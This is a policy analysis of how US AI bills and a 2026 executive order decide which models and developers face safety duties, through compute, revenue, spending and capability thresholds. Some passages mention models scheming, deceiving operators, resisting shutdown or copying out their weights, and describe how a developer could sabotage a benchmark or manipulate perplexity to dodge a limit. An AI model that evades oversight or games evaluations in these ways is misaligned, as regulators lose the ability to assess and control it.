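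Capability matters only once a system is in the programme, when the department would test it for loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to infrastructure and "scheming behavior" (deceiving the people in charge of the system). The department would have to recommend a permanent form of oversight within 360 days, possibly including licences. Hawley said the results would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks". Blumenthal said AI companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing.

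The bill applies to anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use but does not say how much modification is substantial. A start-up that fine-tunes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations might have to meet all of the bill's requirements, although SB 53 would probably exempt the start-up. The bill also defines "computing power" to include resources used to run a model, so someone might count those operations too, but the words "was trained using" are a good reason to count only training.

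The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition by rule, and the bill would not limit that definition to compute. The new definition would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, whereas federal rules normally take effect unless Congress acts to stop them. Like a bill, a joint resolution must pass both chambers in the same form and then be signed by the president or enacted over a veto.

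The arrangement protects developers from a sudden change in scope. A company with a model at 5 × 10^25 operations could plan its release knowing that no official acting alone could bring the model into the programme. The arrangement also leaves a politically important decision to elected legislators. That matters more here than in a reporting law, because under the programme companies can be required to disclose their most valuable secrets and the fines have no upper limit.

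The drawback is that the old number stays in force unless Congress acts. The bill has no deadline for a vote or special procedure to stop a committee from ignoring the rule. In practice, the Secretary's proposal would have little more force than the recommendations in the Romney bill, although it would give Congress a finished text to vote on.

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, then by the end of the seven-year programme developers could match a model that took 10^26 operations at the start with about 5 × 10^22. Even if the department's own tests showed that such models were dangerous, the Secretary would have no power to include them.

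An outdated threshold can also cover too many systems. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that 10^26 has no strong technical basis and, citing Epoch AI's projection for 2030, that a threshold meant for a handful of systems could soon cover a couple of hundred. If that projection proved right, the department would have to offer tests for all of them, and the Secretary could not raise the threshold to reduce the workload. The bill provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes, whereas the Romney bill authorised $50 million.

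The same review calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme", because the developer must supply information or pay fines, and predicts that it would grow into active regulation. Daniel Ho of Stanford University called testing before release important "but not enough". He wanted developers to also report harmful incidents after release, and the bill has no standing system for that.

Caputo (2025) argues that all the bills that rely on training compute assume developers improve their models mainly by enlarging pre-training, and that recent developments have undermined this assumption. If so, the Secretary would need to replace the metric as well as the threshold, and Congress would have to approve a much more technical change.

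The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, still showed no further action in June 2026.

### Counting users

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act relies much more on how many people use a model. Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo, both Democrats, introduced the first version in December 2023, and it lapsed at the end of that Congress. Beyer introduced a new version in March 2026 with Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat.

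The new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), covers companies that provide a foundation model, or services based on one, if the model meets any one of four criteria:

- It performs well, or someone could easily modify it to perform well, at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, the economy, consumer protection, civil rights, or public health or safety.
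- It has more than 10 million monthly users, including those who reach it through another company's product.
- It has more than 10 million monthly downloads, if users typically download it once.
- Its training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

A user count suits the bill's purpose. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, would require companies to disclose where their training data came from, what the model is for, and how it performs on questions about subjects such as health, elections and hiring. A chatbot with 20 million users can do a lot of damage by giving poor medical advice, even if the model took only 10^24 operations to train. But a user count would be a poor guide to the danger of a model that helps one person make a weapon.

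The first criterion may make the other three almost unnecessary. It resembles the capability condition in Executive Order 14110, but "could pose a significant risk" is looser than the order's wording, and the list of risks is longer. The bill sets no benchmark or minimum score. A general-purpose model that is good at screening job applicants could meet the criterion through the risk to civil rights, even if few people used it. At least 14 days before taking enforcement action, the FTC would have to tell a company that it was covered. This notice would reduce the uncertainty but might come long after release.

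The bill exempts "fully open-source" models but does not define the term. The download criterion is aimed at models that people run on their own machines, many of which have published weights. If the FTC decided that models with published weights but, for example, undisclosed training data were not fully open-source, the criterion would therefore matter mainly for those models.

The FTC could change the numbers for users, downloads and compute by regulation after consulting other agencies. This would be much faster than a joint resolution, and the FTC could change who is covered without a vote in Congress. This power matters less in a disclosure law than it would in a law that can block a release. The clause also lets the FTC change a number of "monthly output instances", but the trigger contains no such number, probably because the drafters removed an older test and forgot to update the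 clause. The House referred the bill to its Committee on Energy and Commerce.

### Benchmark tiers in a model bill

In 2023, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote a first draft of federal legislation that would have required a licence for any model that met at least one of several criteria. One was a score of 70% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The group explained that Llama 2, then the best open model, scored 68.9%, and that regulating anything weaker seemed pointless because people could use Llama 2 instead.

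Critics replied that dozens of modified copies of Llama 2 already scored above 70% and were far from dangerous. The threshold would have become outdated quickly, since DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5% at the end of 2024. Some proposed replacing it with a percentage of the best current score or a measure of effective compute. After similar objections, the Center dropped another criterion, the amount of training data, and said it planned to move to tiers.

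The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill from 2024, combined compute and capability criteria. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* goes through the text clause by clause. A system was of low concern if its final training run used less than 10^24 operations, and its developer had no obligations under the bill. At 10^24 operations, the system became medium-concern, and the developer had to register its training plan and test the system every month. If the system scored 80% on any listed benchmark, the developer had to stop training and report it as a high-concern system, which needed separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and release. A new agency would define a fourth tier later and review the high-concern thresholds every year.

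This comes close to what Heim and Koessler recommended, which was to use compute as an easy first filter and base heavier duties on test results. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, so an equivalent American model would have needed monthly tests, although it would have fallen far below the threshold in the Romney bill. The model bill also made it a crime to sabotage a benchmark score, to deter developers from failing a test on purpose. But a fixed score of 80% could become as outdated as the 70% had, and a high score on a general test does not show that a model is dangerous. Mowshowitz supported much of the bill but thought the 10^24 threshold was too low.

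The draft had no congressional sponsor when the Center promoted it in April 2024, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in the LessWrong post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). No member of Congress gave a public reason for rejecting the tiers, and the bill's other provisions are a likelier explanation for the lack of a sponsor. It would have created a new agency with wide discretion over permits, made developers strictly liable for harm, and let the president seize model weights in an emergency. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". His objection was to the permits and would apply whatever test triggered them.

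Senators who wanted federal oversight also had an easier option in the Romney framework, which appeared a week after the Center for AI Policy's announcement and used a number already familiar from the executive order. In April 2025 the Center published a revised bill, *Model Legislation* (2025), which based permits on independent private audits. The Center was also running out of money, and its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for donations and warned that it would otherwise have to close within 30 days.

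## The FRONTIER Act and its rivals in Congress (2026)

Federal drafters in 2026 started from the trigger that California, New York and Illinois share but changed its test of company size. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The draft combined federal safety rules with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

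According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support a bill. A model's capability therefore helped produce the draft, but the draft does not use capability to decide which developers it covers.

### The revenue floor in the June draft

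The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines a frontier model much as California does, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. But a company counts as a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates also had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. One with more than $500 million is a large frontier developer.

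The state laws use revenue only to decide who owes the heavier duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the additional threshold of $50 million in revenue among the draft's important departures from those laws. The threshold looks modest, since a run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A company that pays for such a run out of its sales would almost certainly exceed the threshold, so it mostly exempts companies that pay with investors' money.

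Critics of New York's revenue test had already objected that it misses developers with rich investors and few sales. New York still imposes its light duties on such developers, but the June draft would have imposed none. For example, the laboratory discussed under SB 53, with $4 billion raised, no sales and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, would not have had to publish a report on its model or tell the government if somebody stole the weights.

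Preemption would have widened the gap. SB 53 regulates model development, so the draft would probably have displaced it, freeing the laboratory from its light duties in California as well. For three years, only Congress could have restored those duties.

### The development-spending test

The sponsors dropped the floor seven weeks later. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, with five original cosponsors including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts developers into three tiers:

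- A frontier developer is any entity that has trained a frontier model or started to train one, whatever its revenue.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in "AI-related development expenditures" over the preceding 36 months.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such expenditures over the same period.

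Both upper tiers use a joint test and count affiliates' money. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes these tiers as "keyed to" development spending but does not explain why the sponsors added it. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, had criticised the June draft. Capitol Releases quotes Purser crediting the improvements to "substantial engagement and feedback". The objection to the revenue floor was probably part of that feedback, though Purser singled out the auditing rules and the narrower preemption.

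The spending test counts money a company has paid or owes for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for it. If a company buys $900 million of chips for training and spreads the cost over five years in its accounts, the full $900 million still counts when the company incurs it. Salaries and failed experiments also count, whereas SB 1047 left salaries out and counted experiments only in part.

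The test also counts spending on all of a company's AI development, not only on its frontier models. A carmaker that spent $1.2 billion on self-driving software over three years would meet the test before starting work on a language model, but it would have no duties until it began training a model with more than 10^26 operations.

The list does not mention the cost of answering customers' questions. Many companies use the same chips for that as for training, and the bill gives no rule for dividing the cost. A company that spends $1.6 billion on shared chips would count $1.28 billion if it attributed 80% of their use to development, and $800 million if it attributed 50%. A laboratory that receives free computing time from a minority investor might also leave out the value of that time, because it has neither paid nor incurred the cost.

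The definition of an affiliate is also flawed. It refers to control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a parent company that owns the developer directly. This is almost certainly a drafting mistake, but it could matter a great deal for a laboratory with no sales and a rich owner.

### What each tier would owe

Duties accumulate, so each tier owes everything that the tiers below it owe.

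| Duty | Frontier developer | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and to law enforcement within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obey emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
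| Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send the department summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement for a public register and pay a fee | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retain a government-licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate, with a report at least every six months | No | No | Yes |

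A large developer's outside auditor checks whether the company did what it promised in its framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. The licensed organisation, which only a very large developer needs, judges whether the precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Emergency orders are the part of the bill most directly based on risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the sponsors' summary, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The power covers companies of any size, but only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the Secretary could not use it against a model trained with 5 × 10^25 even if that model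 were more dangerous.

The lowest tier's duties have more force than in California, where civil penalties apply only to large developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, any frontier developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. A small developer that went 30 days without its required report could owe up to $30 million.

### Three companies

Suppose three companies each train a frontier model. The first is the laboratory without sales, which has spent $2 billion of its investors' money on development. The second is a laboratory that has spent $3 billion over three years and had yearly sales of $15 million, $20 million and $30 million. The third is a bank with yearly revenue of $60 billion. It has spent $700 million on AI over three years and trained one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

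| Company | SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no sales | Light duties | None | Lowest tier |
| Laboratory with $65 million in sales over three years | Light duties | None | Large |
| Bank | Full duties | Large | Lowest tier |

The second laboratory shows how the spending test helps. Its highest annual revenue was $30 million, far below the states' $500 million threshold and also below the June draft's $50 million threshold. The FRONTIER Act classifies the laboratory as a large developer because the Act combines three years of sales. A company with average sales of about $17 million a year qualifies if it also spends at least $1 billion on development.

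The case of the first laboratory shows that the sponsors only partly answered the criticism. It has spent twice the amount required for the large tier, but it falls outside the tier because developers must also meet a revenue test and it has no revenue. It would have to report incidents and publish a report when it releases a model, but it would not need a framework, an audit or a place on the register. The report must include any risk assessments that the developer made under its framework, but this laboratory need not have a framework. If it keeps its model in-house, it does not have to publish a report.

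A test that a company could meet through either revenue or spending would have closed this gap, but it would also have covered the bank as a large developer. A test of spending alone would have moved the first laboratory up and kept the bank in the lowest tier. The revenue condition adds little protection for small firms, because few of them spend $1 billion in three years.

Exempting the bank fits the advice Bommasani and colleagues gave California, to be wary of size tests that cover huge companies only trying out AI. But the bank has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who thinks such a model needs a safety plan has little reason to excuse the bank because it spent $700 million on AI instead of $1 billion.

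The joint test for the top tier could exempt an even larger developer from the most demanding check, an assessment of its precautions by a licensed organisation. A laboratory that spent $30 billion over three years and earned $4.5 billion would not need one. The exemption would probably be brief for a company with fast-growing sales, because the totals are recalculated on the first day of every month rather than in the next calendar year, as under SB 53. A developer that moves up a tier normally has 90 days to comply.

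### Thresholds that can only rise

Section 3(f) lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation, but the bill gives no power to reduce them. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the result with reasons.

In using this power, the Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level best calculated to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that do not. The factors to consider include progress in algorithms and hardware, the changing cost of training, inflation and the effect on the companies concerned.

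Progress in algorithms is usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. If methods improved as fast as in the SB 1047 example, developers could match a model that took 10^26 operations with about a ninth as many by the first review, two years after enactment. If government tests had shown the original model to be dangerous, the Under Secretary would have good evidence that 10^26 was too high and a duty to take the progress in algorithms into account, but could respond only by leaving the threshold unchanged.

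Cheaper hardware is a better reason to raise the threshold, as Heim and Koessler had argued. A higher threshold would keep the official's attention on the leading models as more companies became able to afford 10^26 operations.

The argument is weaker for the spending threshold. At 3% inflation, $1 billion at enactment would be equivalent to about $1.06 billion two years later. But if the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, chip time that cost $1 billion at enactment would cost about $520 million by then. Falling chip prices would therefore justify a large cut in the threshold, but officials could make only the small increase justified by inflation.

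Section 3(f) lets officials narrow the law's coverage but not widen it, and there are reasonable arguments for this. Developers below the thresholds get the same certainty as under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and here that status protects them from emergency orders as well as paperwork. If a threshold covers too many companies, officials can correct it without waiting for Congress. But only Congress could correct a threshold that covers too few, which is the more dangerous mistake in a law about catastrophes. Section 3(f) is more one-sided than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which requires a vote of Congress for a change in either direction, and than SB 1047, which let an agency lower the compute threshold.

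Raising the compute threshold could also remove developers from every tier at once, because every tier requires a developer to have trained a frontier model. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations to train. If that is right and the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27, the law would no longer cover even Grok 4's developer, unless it had trained another model above the new threshold.

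The bill provides little legal basis for the office that would make these decisions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions establishes the Under Secretary's post, although the bill gives that person several sets of regulations to write within 180 days. A smaller flaw is that the provision granting power over the thresholds identifies them by subsection letters, but section 2 numbers its definitions. A court would probably overlook this error, because each letter's place in the alphabet matches the number of the correct definition.

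### How the July bill would affect state laws

The July bill replaced the June draft's general preemption of laws on model development with a narrower clause. According to the sponsors' summary, the clause would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI. States could still apply general laws, protect minors, regulate particular uses of AI and set rules for their own purchases.

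Readers disagreed about whether this applied to laws already in force. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong essay, interprets the bill as displacing California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law, while the essay on the Under Secretary describes a ban on new laws. The broader reading is more likely, although the word "new" supports the narrower one. The summary names those three laws as examples of what the clause is "aimed at", and the governors had signed all three by then.

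On that reading, the bank in the example would no longer need a framework under any state's law, and federal law would not require one either. Each increase under section 3(f) would have a similar effect. A developer that left federal coverage would still be an AI developer, so states might be unable to regulate its safety disclosures instead.

*Congress moves at tech pace* also criticises the sponsors for dropping the June draft's whistleblower protections. The July bill lets any member of the public report an incident through a confidential channel, but it would not protect employees who did so from dismissal. California's whistleblower rules might remain in force, because the summary does not list employment protection among the subjects that states could not regulate.

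### Designation by the Commerce Department

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), in a text dated 23 June, contains no compute, revenue or spending threshold. (Moran, a Texas Republican, is not the Senator Jerry Moran who worked on the Romney framework.) The House bill gives the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to establish "capability or other thresholds" by regulation and to designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety.

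In setting the thresholds, the Secretary must give particular weight to whether a model can do the things that the bill makes reportable. Developers would have to report such events or discoveries within seven days. They include:

- attempts by the model to evade human oversight, deceive its operators or resist shutdown
- theft of the weights, or attempts by the model to copy them out
- abilities that could materially help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
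- an unprompted ability to speed up AI research in ways that could have serious security implications
- near misses, where only luck or somebody else's conduct prevented serious harm

This is a capability criterion for deciding whom the law covers, and it could include developers that every compute-based bill leaves out. The Secretary could designate a distilled model trained with 4.5 × 10^24 operations, or a specialised biological model trained with far fewer than 10^26. The law could also cover a company that modified a covered model if its changes made the model meet one of the thresholds.

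The drawback is that nobody is covered until the Secretary issues regulations, and a developer planning a model today cannot calculate whether it will be. Designation by regulation could also be slow. If the Secretary had to name each model, a developer might replace a model before the rule naming it took effect. A regulation that designated every model above a stated test score would avoid this delay, but would bring back the problem of choosing a score that does not go out of date.

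The Secretary would also need to learn what undesignated models can do. The bill's powers to inspect records and demand testimony apply to people already subject to it, and only designated developers submit reports under it. To find a new dangerous model, officials would have to rely on voluntary cooperation, published results or their own tests of models on the market. A rule that developers notify the government when a model passes a simple compute threshold, like the one in Executive Order 14110, would complement the bill well.

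The incentives are otherwise better than in most capability tests, because a developer has less reason to hide a bad result. Governments could not use the contents of a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself, with penalties of up to $2 million a day for failing to report. They could still use the information to prevent or respond to a danger.

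Moran's bill has no general preemption clause, but it would exempt the reports from state disclosure laws and bar states from using them for enforcement. California therefore could not rely on a federal report to punish a breach of SB 53, though it could still act on information it obtained independently.

### The bills of November and December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three stronger proposals that were competing by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

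The three bills differ in how they would oversee AI models. MONITOR would require a licence before release. SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or public use, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and, like MONITOR, would rely on independent verification organisations.

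These differences concern duties and powers more than scope. The comparison gives no compute, revenue or spending figures for any of the three bills, so it does not show whether Trahan kept the July thresholds. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the 19 November announcement of the SAFE outline by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, refers to "frontier models" without giving a numerical threshold. Jacobs said the proposal was "built to adapt as the technology changes", which could describe its trigger, its safety standards or both.

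According to Hashim and colleagues, SAFE would also let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow, or how much they put into developing them. Computing power is one such input, so officials could, for example, allow a company's next model only twice the training compute of its last. Most of the other laws and bills instead use compute to help decide who must comply.

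None of the three would preempt stronger state laws, a sharp change from June. Jacobs called SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it left room for her state to set its own safeguards. Obernolte, who had long sought preemption, had not joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan said they were still talking. Gaps in a federal trigger matter less when states can fill them. For example, if Congress exempted the laboratory with no sales from an audit, Illinois could still require one.

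None of these bills had become law by early December. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing in August for a September committee session on the original FRONTIER Act, with added language on containing AI systems. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor. SAFE was still a discussion draft, and its sponsors released the text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. A separate Senate bill with the same short name, listed in AIP's *SAFE AI Act of 2026* (2026), would ban certain AI models from federal agencies.

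Bills that Congress has not passed before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Even if the new Congress passed SAFE at once, most of its requirements would take effect only 18 months later, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

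## The 2026 US executive order and capability as the test

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, while members of Congress were arguing over thresholds. The order sets up a voluntary government review of advanced AI models before release. It selects models by what they can do, with no published numerical threshold, whereas the 2023 order relied on a count of computing operations.

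### What the signed order contains

The review applies to "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not define the term. Section 3(a) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the threshold at which a model is covered. The Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security lead the work. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials.

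The Director's role is not quite clear. Read literally, the sentence lets the Director set the threshold and leaves open who applies it to a particular model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini interprets the sentence as letting the Director decide whether each model qualifies. The firm also notes that this power belongs to a national security official instead of a civilian body such as the Commerce Department, and it expects a classified process without public rulemaking.

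Only cyber capabilities count under section 3(a). The section would not cover a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but could not hack, although the 2023 order named both dangers.

The signed order contains no compute threshold, although some reports written before the signing described a rule for models above 10^26 operations. The unsigned May draft in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* has no compute threshold either. Trump refused to sign that draft because he thought it might hinder the US lead over China. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the only substantive difference between the two texts is that the signed order lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days instead of 90.

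Under section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that the 30 days come before the release to these partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The firm also warns that the threshold might never become public, in which case developers would have to ask to find out whether a model is covered.

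### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework. It declined to publish the document, although only the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Officials went through it with AI companies the next day.

Public knowledge of the test comes mainly from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, which would make the framework broader than section 3(a), but "state-of-the-art" probably makes it narrower in other respects. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less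 advanced systems.

The closed-source condition does not appear in the signed order. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, also reported the exemption for open models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies they were considering whether to end the exemption.

The exemption is hard to justify on grounds of risk, since an open model is harder to control after release than a closed one that is equally good at hacking. Open models lag closed ones by several months in cyber capabilities, so officials may already have studied a similar closed model by the time an open one appears. This would warn them of what the open model might be able to do, but they would have no chance to examine the open model itself before release.

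Attempts to obtain the document had failed by mid-September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Trump to release it in a joint letter on 9 September. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. On 13 October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

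### Whether the review is really voluntary

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the administration describes the framework as voluntary and as a balance between US leadership in AI and security. Just Security, a law and policy site, says that the president could not lawfully have imposed a licence without a statute authorising it, and that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt.

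The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary "in name only". It cites two events from June. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model widely only after the administration agreed in July. The Center concludes that a company that has seen a competitor lose its products will not feel free to refuse a request.

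Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly described the arrangement to the Chinese business outlet Yicai as a system of soft compliance. She said companies had no real room to refuse once the White House saw a security risk (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

The June events are good evidence of pressure but weaker evidence about the framework, which did not exist yet. Under the order, releasing a model without permission is legal unless officials use some other power to stop it, whereas the licensing systems proposed in some bills in Congress would make it illegal. The Center itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

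If the Center is right, however, the NSA's threshold matters less than it seems, because the threat to a developer is an export-control order, which could apply to a model whether or not the NSA had designated it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the June letter to Anthropic "standardless", so developers would have no published test for such an order either.

### Coverage by signature

The administration's next agreement with the industry does not need a test. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment at the White House to adopt internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* also lists oversight by company boards.

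Coverage depends on signing, so a company that signs cannot avoid it by training just below a threshold or having low revenue, and nobody has to estimate its compute. But a company that does not sign takes on no obligations, however capable its models are. Microsoft, which attended the August meeting and develops advanced models, is not one of the six signatories. A new laboratory would also not be covered until it signed.

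The accord therefore works only for companies willing to accept its duties, and it has no legal penalty for breaking them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### A secret test against a published number

A capability test can cover dangerous models that fall below a compute threshold and exclude harmless ones above it. The table applies three tests to four hypothetical models.

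| Model | More than 10^26 operations | Cyber test in the order | Framework, as Axios describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model, 2 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Closed general-purpose model skilled at cyberattacks, 5 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Covered if it passes the secret threshold | Covered if officials consider it state-of-the-art |
| The same model with published weights | Not covered | Covered if it passes the secret threshold | Not covered |
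| Closed protein-design model, 2 × 10^23 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear |

The order's test fits the risk better for the first three models. It also accounts for better methods, distillation and reinforcement learning, because it measures the finished model instead of what went into it. It does not help with the protein model because a cyber benchmark cannot detect the kind of danger that model poses.

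The government probably keeps its hacking benchmark secret mainly because the details would reveal what its experts know about attacks. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to fail particular questions. However, the order lets officials share assessments with developers, who could gradually work out roughly where the threshold lies.

Coverage is harder to predict under the order than under a compute threshold. With a threshold, a developer knows before training whether a model is covered, while the order requires it to train the model and then ask. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, so the answer may come when customers are already waiting.

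De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical details should stay classified but argues that a developer should be able to predict, before training ends, whether its model will face review. De Mooy cites the precedent of export controls, for which the government has for decades published thresholds such as the bit length of encryption keys while keeping its assessment methods secret. It could likewise publish a simple compute or capability screen for AI and keep the detailed tests classified.

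This is a sensible compromise, close to Heim and Koessler's idea of using compute as a first filter. It would still miss some small, capable models unless officials could also select those for review.

Outsiders also cannot check how officials apply a secret threshold. If two companies submitted equally capable models and the NSA designated only one, neither Congress nor the company with the longer wait could show that officials had treated the companies differently. De Mooy therefore wants written reasons for each decision, a right of appeal and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed and for how long. These would help even if the threshold stayed secret.

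Capability can also change after a test, and the order contains no rule on retesting. A developer might submit a model in March, learn that it is not covered, and improve its hacking skills through further training in May. A benchmark for a single model also may not show what several copies can do when they work together with tools. De Mooy considers this a gap in all current AI laws.

### Perplexity as a published limit

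A capability test can also be public. Officials or laboratories could agree on a published limit for a score that every developer calculates in the same way, such as perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity combines the probabilities p that it gave to the n tokens that actually followed:

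Perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model has to predict the last four words of "After the repairs, the ship left the harbour", each one token, and gives them probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A stronger model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Stronger models score lower, down to a minimum of 1, so a limit would apply to models that scored below an agreed number.

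Perplexity has advantages over compute. It directly measures the error in predicting text, which Heim and Koessler used to link compute to capability. If a developer finds a way to get the same predictions with a tenth of the operations, the model's perplexity stays the same even though its compute falls. Developers can also use scaling laws to forecast perplexity before training, and they can measure it during training without human graders.

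However, a developer could easily manipulate the score to stay on the permitted side of a limit. Suppose the developer of the stronger model halves every probability and spreads the remaining half evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The probability of each correct word falls from 1/2 to just over 1/4, and the perplexity rises from 2 to almost 4. But the most likely token stays the same at every step, so a user who always takes that token gets the same answers.

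The score also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Another model might split the same four words into eight tokens and give the whole phrase the same probability of 1/256. Its perplexity would be the eighth root of 256, which is 2 instead of 4, even though both models predict the phrase equally well.

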